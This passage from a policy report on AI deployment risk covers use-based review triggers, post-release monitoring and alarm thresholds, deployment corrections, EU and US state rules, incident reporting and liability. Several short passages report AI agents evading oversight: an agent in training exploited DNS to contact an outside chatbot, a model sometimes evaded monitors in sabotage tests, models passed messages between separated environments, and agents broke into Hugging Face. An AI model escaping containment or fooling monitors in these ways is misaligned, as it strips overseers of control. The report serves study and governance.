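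None of the three clauses would have prevented the misplaced decimal point in ordinary conditions, because triggers respond to changes in risk. Controlling the risk that people accepted at the start still requires filters, backups or a physical limit on the pump.

### Objections to triggers on use

A developer with 100,000 business customers can't examine every deployment, which would take about 450 full-time staff at one working day per review. With triggers, it only has to review the customers that cross one. If 1% do so in a year, five people could do the reviews, and the customers can do most of the measuring. Detecting changes is a bigger problem. A developer can count its users and see which tools it provides, but it can't see a utility's shift rota, and it may know nothing about people who run published weights. When the developer can't see a change, the trigger depends on someone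 at the deployer noticing it and caring.

Companies may also try to stay just below a threshold. This does little harm when the threshold follows the risk closely. A utility that holds the adviser to 269 recommendations a day to avoid a review also limits its risk. It is a problem when a company can change the measurement without changing the risk, for example by splitting a chatbot into two products with half the users each. The developer should therefore combine the counts for all products that use the same model for similar purposes.

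Small steps can have the same effect. If only increases of 10% or more require a review, ten increases of 9% would more than double the reach without one. Measuring increases from the last full assessment, as the chatbot clause does, prevents this. FDA has a comparable rule for manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan.

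Risk estimates are easier to manipulate than user counts. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate each stage of a biological attack without estimating the total risk. Either would make it harder to reach a desired answer, though the company may still choose the assessors.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies will redefine the terms when a trigger becomes expensive. A company could narrow "reliance" to mean only full automation, or call a new permission a "minor integration". Companies do sometimes accept the cost of a delay, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but that model was not yet on sale. Taking a permission away from thousands of paying customers would probably be much harder.

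Frameworks go out of date, as OpenAI's had by the summer of 2026, so definitions shouldn't all be frozen. A better rule would let a company tighten a trigger at once but loosen it only after 90 days' notice, and would require it to publish its results under both the old and new definitions for a year. Outsiders could then see whether the change had allowed something that the old wording would have stopped. They still couldn't prevent it, so this objection stands as long as the company that profits from a deployment also writes and interprets its triggers.

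Supporters of capability thresholds can also point to their clarity. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, that one finding was enough to require stronger safeguards, without anyone having to study each customer first. A government can apply the same test to every developer, which may be partly why OpenAI wants national safety rules to be "capability-based". This clarity is a good reason to keep capability thresholds for catastrophic misuse, where a single threshold can protect everyone.

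Some triggers based on use are clearer than any capability threshold, so vagueness is a weak reason to reject such triggers in general. A developer can check whether an agent's key opens the customer database, but developers have spent months unable to say whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability in biology. Reliance on AI is harder to measure, so a trigger based on it should specify the drill used to test it, the number of planted errors and the score that counts as a failure.

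## Monitoring a deployment and acting on what it shows

A trigger works only if somebody notices when a deployment meets its condition. Monitoring after release provides that information and can reveal problems for which nobody wrote a trigger. The procedure has five steps:

1. Release the system in stages.
2. Choose signals for each part of the deployment context.
3. Set the level at which each signal raises an alarm.
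4. Investigate alarms.
5. Restrict the deployment, withdraw it, or accept the risk and record why.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and adds more only if it behaves well. A small first stage limits the harm but reveals only fairly common failures. Suppose the invented chatbot's developer sends 1% of its traffic, or 5 million uses a day, to an update that fails dangerously once in 10 million uses, or about once every two days. If users report one failure in five, the developer has about a 50% chance of getting a report in the first week. To be 95% sure of getting at least one, it would have to wait 30 days at 1% of traffic, or three days at 10%. The length of each stage should therefore depend on the rarest failure that would justify stopping the release.

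Changing one condition at a time also helps. The water utility might first use the adviser's recommendations only on day shifts, when an engineer is in the building. If it then added night shifts and a new model version in the same week and errors rose, it couldn't easily tell which change caused the increase.

OpenAI releases models to its own staff as an early stage. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model at this stage can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. For its most capable models, OpenAI reviews the alerts from staff use before a public release. But few of its staff are likely to resemble the chatbot's most vulnerable users, and none are children, so this stage can't replace a small public release.

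### Signals for the four factors

| Factor | Signals | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Blocked actions, new connections, helper agents started | The agent is trying to do more than anyone approved |
| Reach | Conversations a day, share on each topic | People are using the system for something nobody assessed |
| Users | Share who seem to be under 18, sessions longer than two hours | More people at risk are using it, or using it more |
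| What depends on the output | Time taken to approve advice, results of manual drills | People have stopped checking, or could no longer manage alone |

Signals that change before anyone gets hurt are especially useful. The water utility's operators usually approve a dose within two minutes. If the typical time falls to ten seconds, they have probably stopped reading the figures, even if no wrong dose has reached the town yet.

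Some of these signals depend on what people type, and few users want a stranger to read their conversations. A developer can have a model summarise each conversation, leaving out names, then group similar summaries and show staff only the groups above a minimum size, which is roughly how Anthropic's Clio works. This method is good for noticing that, for example, a tenth of conversations now concern medicine, but much worse at finding a plot by three people, because the minimum size hides small groups. It may also be unavailable where a contract forbids data retention.

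### Setting an alarm level

Suppose the chatbot's developer receives an average of 10 reports a week of wrong medicine doses for children. The number varies by chance, so an alarm at 11 would sound constantly. If reports arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a week, the chance of getting exactly *k* in a week follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

When reports average 10 a week, the chance of getting 20 or more in a week, enough to set off the alarm, is about 0.35%. If the true rate doubles to 20 a week, the alarm sounds in about 53% of weeks, so it takes about two weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.53) to sound. The last column of the table assumes that parents report one wrong dose in five, so a doubling, which adds 10 reports a week, means 50 extra wrong doses a week.

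| Alarm level | False alarms | Chance of sounding each week after the rate doubles | Average wait | Extra wrong doses in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.3% of weeks, or about four a year | 90% | 1.1 weeks | 56 |
| 20 | 0.35% of weeks, or one in five or six years | 53% | 1.9 weeks | 94 |
| 25 | 0.005% of weeks, or one in about 400 years | 16% | 6.4 weeks | 319 |

Lowering the alarm level from 20 to 15 adds about four needless investigations a year and prevents about 38 wrong doses each time the rate doubles. For children's medicine, that is probably worth it. Setting the alarm at 25 makes little sense because false alarms are already rare at 20.

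The choice is harder for a developer with many signals. With 50 independent signals like this one, setting the alarm at 20 would produce about nine false alarms a year, but setting it at 15 would produce about four a week. Staff who investigate four false alarms every week may well start closing them unread.

The calculation also assumes that use stays constant. If use grows by half, the average rises to 15 reports a week and the alarm at 20 sounds one week in eight, even though the chatbot is no worse. The developer should adjust the alarm level for the number of conversations. Reports may also not be independent, since one news story can prompt 30 parents to report old mistakes.

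Some events deserve an investigation the first time they happen, such as a child's death or the coding agent opening a database outside its inventory. In an example from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen would lead to an emergency meeting.

### Investigating an alarm

O'Brien and colleagues sort alarms into real incidents, harmless events that the monitor correctly detected (such as an authorised security test), and false alarms. If the chatbot's developer gets 23 reports of wrong doses in a week, it can check for duplicates, see whether use has grown, and ask the model the same questions again. If the errors began on the day of an update, or all concern one medicine, the developer will probably find the cause quickly.

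On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after the investigation began, so letting the person on duty pause the work before they fully understand what has happened would be more useful than a faster off switch, which would have made little difference here.

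OpenAI's central stopping system has another feature worth copying. If the system becomes unavailable, research jobs on frontier models also stop receiving model output, so a fault in the stopping system doesn't leave the models running.

### OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI treats its monitoring of customers' tool use with GPT-6 Astra as a layer of protection against misalignment beyond the model's own alignment. The monitoring also shows where that alignment needs work. It parallels OpenAI's internal monitoring, for which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five layers: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

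Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage. These tests are deliberately adversarial, so they don't show that the model evades monitoring in normal use, and OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. The monitoring's narrow purpose is probably a bigger limitation for deployment risk. A monitor that looks for unauthorised behaviour is unlikely to flag a wrong chlorine dose that the adviser calculated in good faith, so the water utility still needs its own signals.

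OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse after release, including cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and attempts to copy its models. The agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which makes it harder for an attacker to avoid detection by splitting a task between accounts.

When a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if nobody was harmed. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the process OpenAI announced in September for publishing cases of misalignment. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases take longer. The first six cases included models that used an internal software repository to pass messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate.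 The earliest case dated from the previous October, so a customer with a similar problem could have waited almost a year for the warning.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Alarms are meant to catch sudden changes, while periodic reports prompt a developer to recheck its whole assessment. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must describe the safeguards, disclose noteworthy departures from them since the last report, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

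Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds. Neither condition covers a sharp change in how customers use an existing model. Such a change could go unreported until the next regular report, and perhaps longer if the harm is less than catastrophic.

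In its August 2026 report, which covers the period to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model it has no plans to release. Counting customers would not reveal a risk from Model 2, which is a good reason to report on internal use separately.

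Anthropic's monitoring for misalignment is also most detailed for use by its own staff. Its February report listed automatic checks of internal coding sessions and proposed code changes, along with a way for external users to report problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that Anthropic's offline monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, now also covers most other internal use of frontier agents.

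The August report's most useful disclosure is that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so the channel looks safe. A developer could catch such a gap by comparing the daily number of conversations in each access channel with the number its filters checked.

Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it didn't have to. Outsiders can also test the reports' reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one of the February report's conclusions rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had become too capable for most of the relevant tests. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review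 when a report covers a model past the policy's threshold for automated research and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request an outside review of any report, but that review may be private.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

O'Brien and colleagues call the available responses "deployment corrections" and divide them into five kinds. The examples here are for the invented deployments.

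| Correction | Example |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Suspend accounts that repeatedly seek help with poisons |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of commands the coding agent can run in an hour |
| Restrict abilities or features | Turn off the chatbot's memory |
| Restrict uses | Stop the chatbot from recommending doses for children |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from every customer |

In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the hourly limit on requests to a model that people have used safely for a long time. This makes autonomous agents practical, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work. Months later, after identifying the attackers, it lifts the restored limit. Because the danger came from a change in access, the company could remove much of the danger without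 withdrawing the model.

Withdrawal gets harder as customers come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before much could depend on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals have used for two years could itself cause deaths. It could also send customers to a less cautious competitor, which gives the developer a reason to delay.

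O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree before release on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. The contract should also give the developer the right to impose corrections. They warn that limiting the model's role from the start may be safer for some uses than relying on a fallback.

The proposal to exempt safety-critical customers from a shutdown works better against misuse than against faults. If strangers are using the model to plan attacks, the supplier can cut them off and keep serving the water utility. But if the model starts miscalculating doses, an exemption would leave it running where its mistakes can do the most harm. The utility's drills in setting doses by hand therefore help the supplier too, because they make it easier to withdraw a faulty model quickly.

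Sometimes the right decision is to accept the risk. If the rate of wrong doses has doubled but parents would make more mistakes without the chatbot, the developer may reasonably keep the chatbot running while working on a fix. The developer should record who accepted the higher rate, why, and when the decision expires. It should also keep comparing reports with the original 10 a week, because a later rise to 40 would look like only a doubling if compared with 20.

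### Open-weight models

O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable. Developers also can't see how people use these models, so much of the useful monitoring has to happen before publication. A developer can offer the model through its own service for several months, learn how people misuse it, and only then decide whether to publish the weights.

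After a developer publishes a model's weights, download counts and the number of modified versions on sites such as Hugging Face roughly show how far the model has spread. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a product with a million users, so usage figures from hosting companies would help. Security firms and police may also find that the model has been used in attacks. The developer should keep testing the published weights with new tools and training methods. If it finds a serious danger, it can warn likely victims, help them prepare and withhold the next model's weights, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

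Developers of closed models need to keep track of open models too. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to find ways past a different company's filters, and that company has to withdraw its own model.

### Third-party hosting

A developer may see little of what happens when another company runs its model or builds a product on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that monitoring end users may also be relevant to these downstream developers. These companies could send the original developer monthly counts of blocked requests, serious complaints and shutdowns, broken down by type of use, without sharing any conversations. That would let the original developer notice a fault that seems minor to each of 50 companies but affects them all.

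### Unreported harm

Most people who get a bad answer never report it, and some never realise that it was bad. A developer can estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a chatbot's developer receives 40 reports of wrong doses in four weeks, while poison centres record 30 cases involving the chatbot, and six cases appear on both lists. The developer knew about six of the poison centres' 30 cases, or one in five. If its 40 reports are also one in five of all cases, there were about 200, although the two lists together contain only 64. The true number is probably higher if serious cases are more likely to reach both lists.

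Public databases can provide a further list of incidents, and incident-reporting laws could make those databases more complete. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where harm could plausibly happen. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classes OpenAI's warning about its future models as a hazard. An assessor estimating the rate of harm should count only incidents. The monitor draws on news articles, so it will miss harms that journalists haven't covered, and its counts may rise just because the press has become more interested in AI.

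### Slow harm

A gradual change can fail to set off an alarm that a sudden one would trigger. If reports of wrong doses rise by 2% a week, they double in 35 weeks. A developer that recalculates its normal level every month will see a rise of only about 8% each time, which is easy to mistake for chance. As with growth in reach, the developer should instead measure the change since the last full assessment.

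Adding up reports over several weeks also helps detect smaller rises. If the true rate goes from 10 reports a week to 15 and stays there, the weekly alarm at 20 has about a 41% chance of sounding within four weeks. An alarm at 59 reports over four weeks has about a 57% chance, and would sound falsely about once in 26 years.

Some slow harms produce no reports, because people rarely complain that they have lost a skill or drifted away from their friends. Health records, school results and national surveys can reveal such changes, and they include people who don't use the product. But researchers can't easily use them to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that changed in the same years. A staged release can make this easier. If the developer introduces a feature in randomly chosen regions six months before the others, researchers can compare the regions during that time, though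 six months may be too short for the slowest harms.

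## Dividing duties between developers, deployers and governments

The signs that a deployment is becoming more dangerous rarely all reach the same organisation. The developer knows about changes to the model, while the water utility knows about changes to its staff's shifts. A regulator could compare dozens of utilities, but only if they send it the information.

| | What it can see | What it can change |
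|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results; use of its own service | The weights, filters, access terms and updates |
| Supplier that builds a product on the model | Complaints from all its customers | The product's design, and when to adopt a new model |
| Deployer | Staffing, equipment, the people affected, mistakes that staff catch | Permissions, human checks, physical limits, whether to use the product at all |
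| Regulator | Reports from many deployments | Rules, penalties and sometimes withdrawal |

### How a risk falls between them

Suppose a supplier built the control-room adviser on the developer's model, and the utility has installed the shutdown system and the separate human check. The utility accepts at most 0.0001 poisonings a year. The developer then releases an update that fixes several problems but makes errors 30% more common, and the utility cuts its night shift, so people miss 13% of wrong doses instead of 10%.

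| Change | Calculation | Poisonings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.73 × 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.000073 |
| The update alone | 0.949 × 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.000095 |
| The shift cut alone | 0.73 × 0.13 × 0.001 | 0.000095 |
| Both | 0.949 × 0.13 × 0.001 | 0.000123 |

The deployment would stay within its limit after either change alone, but the two together put it 23% over. The developer can measure the rise in errors because its chatbot now fails 6,500 times a day instead of 5,000, but it doesn't know about the night shift. The utility does, but it would need decades of its own records to notice the rise in errors.

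A regulator or supplier that collected reports from every utility could detect a larger fault much sooner than any one utility could. Suppose 50 utilities use the adviser and an update triples its error rate. Each utility would see a dangerous recommendation every five or six months instead of every 16, which it could easily mistake for bad luck. Across all 50, the total would rise from about three a month to nine. At the old error rate, nine or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in 20 years, so the regulator or supplier would probably see the problem within weeks.

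### Duties by use in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which put a system or model on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use a system in their work. It covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Part of the Act regulates AI systems by their intended use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The deployer has to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. If the system seems dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the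 provider and the authorities.

Whether the adviser counts as high-risk may depend on how its supplier describes it, even though the risk to the town is the same under any description. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to its introductory notes, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The notes exclude systems meant solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate work. A supplier could therefore market the adviser as a way to use chlorine efficiently and argue that it isn't high-risk, but a regulator could reply that utilities add chlorine to stop people getting ill.

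The Act also exempts critical infrastructure from its requirement that some deployers assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. So even if the adviser is high-risk, the utility has no clear duty to write anything like a deployment profile.

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the utility set up a general office assistant to warn of contamination, for example, it would have to document and test a system whose model it can't inspect. The assistant's original provider would normally have to supply information and technical access, but not if it had expressly ruled out turning the assistant into a high-risk system, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out. The provider could rule this out in a sentence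 of the product's terms, and the utility would then have to meet its duties without most of that help.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The European Commission can add other models to the class.

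Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model, including computing power, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The number of registered end users is also a criterion. The business-user threshold is a legal version of a reach trigger, but it counts a utility that supplies 300,000 people and a florist as one user each, so it doesn't measure how much depends on each of them.

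A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories have to consider a model's access to tools and critical infrastructure, its number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of particular groups. They set points for re-evaluating the model, which can depend on who has access as well as on training. They also have to update their report on a model if a material change in its use undermines the case for accepting the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a promise to do this that follows the Code closely.

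The Code requires outside evaluators too, but according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, a developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the developer can't find suitable experts. The Code's main limitation for the utility is its focus on systemic risks, since an accident in one town is probably too small to count.

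Supervision is also divided between the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most deployers. If one company makes both the model and the adviser, the AI Office may supervise the adviser too, although some sectors keep their own regulators. A national authority that wants the AI Office to act on such a system could wait up to four months to learn whether the Office intends to.

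### The dates after the 2026 amendments

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
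| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

The Annex III duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need weren't ready, so the start was postponed. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were available, but Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*.

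Systems already on the market by the deadline generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. If the utility installs a high-risk version of the adviser in November 2027, the full duties would apply after a significant redesign but not after a cut to the night shift, which changes only the deployment.

### What California and New York leave out

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Both put duties on developers but not on deployers. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of their requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

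Both laws define catastrophic risk by the size and cause of the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model with little human control, or a model escaping control. A misplaced decimal point that poisoned 3,000 people would meet the requirement for size but probably not the one for cause.

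According to the California State Assembly's summary, SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer must also report to the state on catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, according to the California Legislature. This reporting duty is one of the few places where the law takes account of context. Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, argues for such rules in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) because safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

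SB 53 follows the approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, and the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, since acting early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave people unprotected. But the evidence comes mostly from developers, so it will contain little about the conditions where a model is used, such as staff shifts, equipment like pumps, or whether people have stopped checking its output.

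The laws also leave much of the verification optional. Legislators removed mandatory outside audits from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though Illinois kept them in its law. CSIS compared these laws in mid-2026 and found that proposals to let authorities shut down a model had lost support.

California revived that idea on 18 November 2026. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Gavin Newsom's office recommends that the state:

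- set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting them write their own;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting and require tested plans for shutting models down;
- have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

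These recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Testing during deployment could bring in much more context if the testers visit customers rather than only examine the model again. Before using the shutdown power, the state should also know which hospitals and utilities can manage without the model.

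Federal policy makes this less certain. President Trump's administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and the federal scheme for testing models before release is voluntary.

### Who has to report an incident

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, and the deployer must tell the provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
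| EU Code of Practice | The model's developer | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 | The developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The developer | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same kind of danger |

Suppose the adviser recommends a dangerous dose and 30 people need hospital treatment. If the adviser is a high-risk system under the EU's rules, the utility has to tell the supplier, and the supplier has to tell a national authority. The developer would probably have nothing to report under California's SB 53. The utility's water regulator would learn of the poisoning but might not learn that a model was involved or which version it was.

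None of these deadlines applies if an operator catches the wrong dose. That is a serious gap, because near misses are far more common than poisonings. If operators across 50 utilities caught 90% of wrong doses, there would be about 33 near misses a year and, even without shutdown systems, fewer than four poisonings.

Britain has no such law for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps, along with the power to stop a model and clear rules on liability.

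### Regulating uses, models or companies

These laws reflect three views about what governments should regulate. One is that they should regulate uses of AI, as IBM argued before the US Senate in 2023, with the strictest rules for uses that could harm people most. Newsom made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, objecting that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. This approach suits the utility well because a water regulator already understands chlorine, and a control room needs different rules from a recipe chatbot.

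The best objection is that some harm occurs outside any approved use. Someone who wants to make a poison won't register that purpose with a regulator. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. A general-purpose model can also do so many things that no list of uses will be complete.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours rules for the most capable models and their developers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of development. The case for regulating models is that only the developer can fix a dangerous ability at its source, and one fix protects every customer. The best objection, also found in Newsom's veto message, is that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large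 ones covered by a threshold. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million to develop, although the work leading up to it probably cost far more.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should instead regulate the companies that develop frontier AI, identified by features such as research spending. Such rules can cover a company's security, its internal use of AI and models it never releases, and they spare small firms. A proposed California ballot measure would have taken this approach by creating a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal impact estimate report* (2026). The main objection is that dangerous abilities spread, so a small company that modifies a powerful open model could escape rules written for large developers, as could everyone who deploys it.

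People in all three camps also disagree about how strict the first rules should be. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Newsom's office thinks that leaving the standards to companies creates a conflict of interest.

Rules on use, rules on models and rules on companies each prevent accidents that the others miss. Only rules on use are likely to cover the utility's night shift. Rules on models do more to reduce the risk from a model that 20 million strangers can ask about poisons, and rules on companies do more to reduce the risk of an agent escaping from a test. The EU combines rules on use with rules on models, so its approach fits deployment risk better than SB 53 does, though its rules on use won't apply for another year.

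### OpenAI's division of cybersecurity duties

OpenAI proposed a different division on 21 October 2026, at least for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, inference providers (companies that host and run models), deployers and users. For the invented coding agent, that might mean:

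| Party | What it controls | A reasonable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and weights | Train it to resist hidden instructions, and protect the weights |
| Inference provider | The servers that run it | Keep customers' data apart, and record which version ran |
| Deployer | The agent's tools and keys | Remove dangerous combinations of permissions |
| User | An account and its approvals | Protect the password, and read a command before approving it |

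Giving inference providers duties is sensible because they may be the only ones who can stop a model with published weights from running for a particular customer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give them none unless they are also developers.

The parties can each secure what they control and still produce an unsafe combination. The update and the shift cut were each within the control of the organisation that made the change. Each party's duty to secure its own system therefore needs to include telling the others about changes that affect theirs. Users should have the lightest duties, since someone who receives a convincing wrong answer has little control.

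### Liability

Liability determines who pays after harm occurs. It can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to fix problems that no regulator has thought of. But when several companies contributed to the harm, each can blame another, and the injured person may not be able to see the evidence. A supplier's contract can also make its customer, such as a utility, bear most of the cost.

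The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and if several are liable for the same harm, the person can claim the full amount from any of them. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

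California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but these don't compensate victims. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Victims can still sue under older laws, and the states' lawsuits against OpenAI may show how well those laws apply to chatbots.

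Liability works better for the chatbot's frequent small harms than for a rare disaster. One poisoning could already bankrupt the utility, so the threat of paying ten times as much would hardly make it more careful. The people who set its safety budget might also never see a poisoning during their careers.

### The information each party must pass on

| From | To | What to pass on | When |
|---|---|---|---|
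| Developer | Suppliers and deployers | Known failures, changes in error rates, uses it has ruled out | Before each update |
| Inference provider | Developer and deployers | The version running, security breaches, unexpected shutdowns | At once for a breach |
| Supplier | Developer and regulator | Failures across all its customers, by type of use | Monthly |
| Deployer | Supplier and regulator | What depends on the output, new permissions, harm and near misses | Before a planned change; within days of an incident |
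| Regulator | All of them | Patterns across deployments, without customers' names | As soon as a pattern appears |

Fear of lawsuits can stop companies from reporting near misses. American aviation reduces this problem by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. SB 53 protects companies by exempting incident reports from public records requests. That may make developers more candid, but it also prevents a utility from reading a report about the model it uses. The utility has to rely on the state's annual summary, which could arrive months after the fault.

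The information doesn't have to reveal much. In the example of the update and the night shift, the developer could have told its customers that errors had become 30% more common without disclosing anything about how it trained the model. The utility could then have worked out that it still needed the second operator.
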